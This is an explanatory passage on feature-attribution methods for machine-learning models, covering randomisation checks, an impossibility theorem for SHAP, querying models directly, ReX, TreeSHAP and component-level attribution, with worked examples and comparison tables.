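Randomising a model's weights should change a black-box method's explanations, because the method calculates its scores from the model's outputs. If a randomised network gives nearly the same output for every masked copy, its Shapley values and LIME coefficients will be close to zero, and its RISE scores will be nearly equal. The map can still show the outlines of the superpixels and the zeros that occlusion gives to parts matching their replacement values.

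In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) randomised only the last layer of a network and measured the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. A lower correlation means the explanation changed more.

| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.11 |
| Gradient | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 |
| Removing one part at a time | 0.49 |

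Removing one part at a time changed the least. Part of the 0.49 may come from such zeros, which are the same both times.

The low figure for SHAP may reflect noise in its maps rather than their quality. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise does very well on such checks because two random maps have nothing in common. Hsieh and colleagues themselves describe SHAP's maps of ImageNet photographs as rather noisy. Running SHAP twice on the unchanged network with different seeds would provide a baseline. If the two maps correlated at only 0.2, a correlation of 0.11 after randomisation would mean little.

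Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should sometimes change only slightly when a model's upper layers are randomised. The lower layers stay intact, and if they don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should get a low score both before and after. In ResNet-34, shortcut connections carry signals around the randomised layers, and the class scores after randomisation were still clearly correlated with the original ones.

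The check also ranks methods differently from removal tests. Guided backpropagation fails the check, but it did much better than plain or integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the fall in the class score. Removal tests also have faults, so this result does not show that guided backpropagation is good. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the model's weights, but warn against using the check alone to choose or reject a method.

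For a black-box method, a more direct test is to compare the outputs v(S) before and after a change to the model. If many outputs change but the explanation doesn't, the explanation doesn't reflect the change, as with the altered dog classifier. Randomising the weights requires access to them, but this comparison requires only query access to both versions of the model.

### An impossibility theorem

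A user often wants the answer to a specific question, such as whether a higher income would improve an applicant's credit score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP values cannot reliably answer questions of this kind. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a reference group. Lundberg and Lee called this local accuracy.
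- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

The theorem also assumes that the reference group includes some values outside the narrow range the user is asking about. It further assumes that the possible models can combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it, as ordinary neural networks can.

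A model with one feature, income, shows the problem. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, while half of the reference group earns $20,000 and half earns $60,000. The SHAP value is then the output at $40,000 minus the average of the outputs at $20,000 and $60,000. The table gives the outputs of four possible models, each linear between the listed incomes.

| Model near $40,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 | $40,000 | $45,000 | $60,000 | SHAP value |
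|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Falling | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Flat | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Rising | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

An applicant with a SHAP value of +0.2 can't tell from it whether a small raise would help, hurt or make no difference. The first and last models are identical between $35,000 and $45,000 but have different SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, there is a model that combines any given behaviour near the input with any given attribution. Linearity extends the result to many features, because the model can ignore the others.

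Suppose a user applies a rule to the SHAP value to decide whether the model is rising or falling. The SHAP value is +0.2 for both of the first two models, so the rule can't distinguish them. If the user answers "rising" 70% of the time at that value, they are right 70% of the time about the rising model and 30% of the time about the falling one. The two rates add up to 100%, as they would for someone who guessed without the explanation.

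The theorem concerns the worst case among all models the assumptions allow, so trained models could still be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues examined this possibility first for a family of simple curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, and proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To get the correct answers, they shifted the feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and reran the network.

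SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Gradients and a version of LIME that makes small random changes to the input did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. However, the features in the image tests were single pixels, and people rarely use a heatmap to find out what would happen if one pixel were slightly brighter.

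The result is more worrying for tabular data, where people do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The last row of the table above shows why a value near zero doesn't imply this.

The theorem does not cover occlusion, RISE or LIME, because their scores need not add up to the difference in output. It also requires features that can take more than a few values. When the user can only keep or remove a part, the more relevant problem is that different dog classifiers can have the same explanation scores.

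*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete when the features are collinear (largely repeat one another). Suppose two columns record nearly the same measurement, and the random seed used in training determines which one the model relies on. A faithful ranking would place that column above the other, so retraining could reverse the order. Declaring a tie would make the ranking stable but incomplete. The proof holds for any attribution method, so access to the model's weights doesn't avoid the problem.

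### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then querying the model to answer it. The applicant in the example could query the model at $40,000 and at $45,000 and compare the two outputs.

More general questions take more. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output is sensitive to any change in one feature within a range of width δ. The user tries n random values in that range and checks whether the output moves. If the model's slope never exceeds L, and the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the range, the chance of detecting this is

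1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

With a maximum slope of 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each try has a 40% chance of detecting the change, so five tries detect it about 92% of the time. The test never flags a feature that has no effect.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features may matter only in combination. For ten pixels that form a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a 90% chance of detection, since each try succeeds with a probability of roughly 0.4^10, or about one in 10,000. So many queries are needed because the guarantee has to hold for every model with limited slope. A user who only wants to know whether covering the watermark changes the diagnosis needs just two queries.

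### Spending more queries

Direct tests require the user to have a question in mind. Someone who doesn't yet know what to ask can use the extra queries for a more detailed explanation. Interaction scores show which parts of the input act together, and anchors give one set of conditions that is almost always enough to produce the prediction.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that still gives the original label when everything else is masked. A part's *responsibility* is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that contains it, or 0 if no such set contains it.

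Suppose the classifier labels the dog image "dog" when its score is at least 0.5. The minimal sets are again the head alone and the body with the tail, so the head has a responsibility of 1, the body and tail have 1/2 each, and the grass has 0. In both additive models from the start of this section, the body and tail together score below 0.5, so the head is the only minimal set and the body and tail have a responsibility of 0. Responsibility therefore distinguishes models that share Shapley values or RISE scores. But it doesn't detect the altered classifier, because none of the changes to its scores crosses the threshold.

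Finding exact minimal sets is impractical for a real image, so the program ReX approximates them:

1. Cut the image into four random rectangles and run the model on every combination of them.
2. Take a combination that keeps the original label, and cut its rectangles into four again. While dividing one rectangle, leave the others in the combination visible.
3. Continue until the rectangles contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same responsibility.
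4. Repeat the process from 20 random starting points and average the results.
5. Starting with an empty image, add pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

ReX uses only the model's label, so it works even if a company's interface hides the probabilities. The number of times it runs the model grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas an exact search would have to consider every subset of them. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, ReX found that the rear wheel alone was enough for the label "bus". It found four separate explanations in a photograph of a starfish.

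Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods by adding pixels in the order each method's map ranked them until the label returned. The table shows the average share of each ImageNet photograph that was needed.

| Method | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% |

ReX took about 6 seconds per image, including this last step. LIME took about 4 seconds and RISE about 10 to create a map alone, while Grad-CAM was almost instantaneous. ReX is designed to find small sets, so the comparison favors it. All the methods used their default settings, which may partly explain KernelSHAP's poor results. On the insertion test, LIME did better than ReX on ViT, scoring 0.73 against 0.69.

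Small sets of pixels are especially prone to missingness bias, because the filling may cover 97% of the image. The same pixels might not be enough for the model to assign the label against a different background.

### Using the model's structure

Knowing how a model works can make an explanation faster to compute and more exact without making it more specific. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for models made of decision trees.

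A program can find v(S) for one set of known columns by walking down each tree. At a split on a known column, it follows the input's branch. At a split on an unknown column, it follows both branches and weights the results by the share of training cases that went each way. Repeating this for all 2^M sets takes far too long if there are many columns. TreeSHAP walks down each tree once for all the sets together, tracking what proportion of them reaches each leaf.

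For T trees with L leaves and a depth of D, the calculation takes on the order of T · L · D² steps, compared with T · L · M · 2^M for the separate walks, where M is the number of columns. With 100 trees, 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 30 columns, it takes about 230,000 steps instead of 200 trillion. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) emphasises that the results are exact, so they contain no sampling error.

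They are still Shapley values, however, and just as generic.

TreeSHAP can also make an explanation depend on details that never affect the output. Sarpong and Commey distinguish its *path-dependent* version, which uses the walk described above, from its *interventional* version, which uses marginal removal. Suppose two yes-or-no columns always agree in the training data, with equal numbers of yes and no, and a tree returns 1 only if both are yes. One tree checks column A first and another checks column B first, but they give the same output for every possible input. For a case with two yeses, the path-dependent values are:

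| Tree | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Checks A first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Checks B first | 0 | 0.5 |

The interventional version gives each column 0.25 in both trees. An engineer studying how a tree is built might want to see the order of the splits, but that order would mislead an applicant who wants to know what affected the decision.

For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for small components of the network and combines them backwards through the layers, following DeepLIFT. The result is exact for a linear model but otherwise an approximation. For example, if a network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0), with an input of (2, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), Deep SHAP gives the two inputs 2 and −1, while their Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. Deep SHAP is therefore not always exact for this type of network, although Sarpong and Commey list it among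 the exact cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that gradients reliably answer questions about sufficiently small changes to the input, which SHAP does not. With access to the network, one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for the whole input. Without it, a user has to change each value slightly and run the model again, which takes 150,528 extra runs for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and seven for a table with seven columns. In Hsieh and colleagues' timings on ImageNet, a gradient took 0.02 seconds, removing one part at a time took 0.85 seconds and SHAP took 112 seconds.

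These faster methods are less general. Sakowicz notes that class activation maps, which preceded Grad-CAM, required users to retrain the network and adapt the method by hand to each architecture. Grad-CAM does not require retraining, but in Chockler and colleagues' comparison it did far worse on ViT than on ResNet50, and another white-box method ran only on ResNet50. ReX, LIME and RISE ran unchanged on every network, though they also needed a larger share of the image on ViT.

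### Looking inside the network

Gradients and Grad-CAM still produce heatmaps, which don't show how a network uses the highlighted region. To find out whether it relies on fur or ears, researchers can study the network's components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores the components of language models, including attention heads, which move information between words. These scores can distinguish two models that give the same answers but compute them differently, which no method based only on outputs can do.

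They also require a lot of computation. The main comparison of attention heads and neighbouring components used 2,000 backward passes per method, and each method needs full access to the model. Component scores also share some problems with image-region scores. Switching off a component requires a replacement for its usual signal, and a component may matter only in combination with others. A list of important components shows researchers where in the network to look, but they still have to work out what each one does.

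### When to keep the model closed

Often a black-box method is the only option. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that companies' interfaces to language models provide neither gradients nor attention weights. Black-box methods also keep the flexibility that Ribeiro and colleagues valued, such as being able to compare unrelated models in the same terms.

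Someone with access to a model's internals may still prefer to test outputs. A deployed system can include filters, several models and handwritten rules, and the gradient of one network doesn't show how the other parts behave. Querying the whole system is the most direct way to find out what it does. White-box methods are more useful when the user wants to repair a network, predict how it will behave on new kinds of input, or distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same outputs.

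Developers can build models that make black-box explanations misleading, and Adebayo and colleagues cite attacks on white-box explanations too. An auditor who suspects such manipulation should not rely on heatmaps alone. Direct tests on realistic cases, such as changing only an applicant's sex, are harder to dismiss because their results are the system's own decisions.
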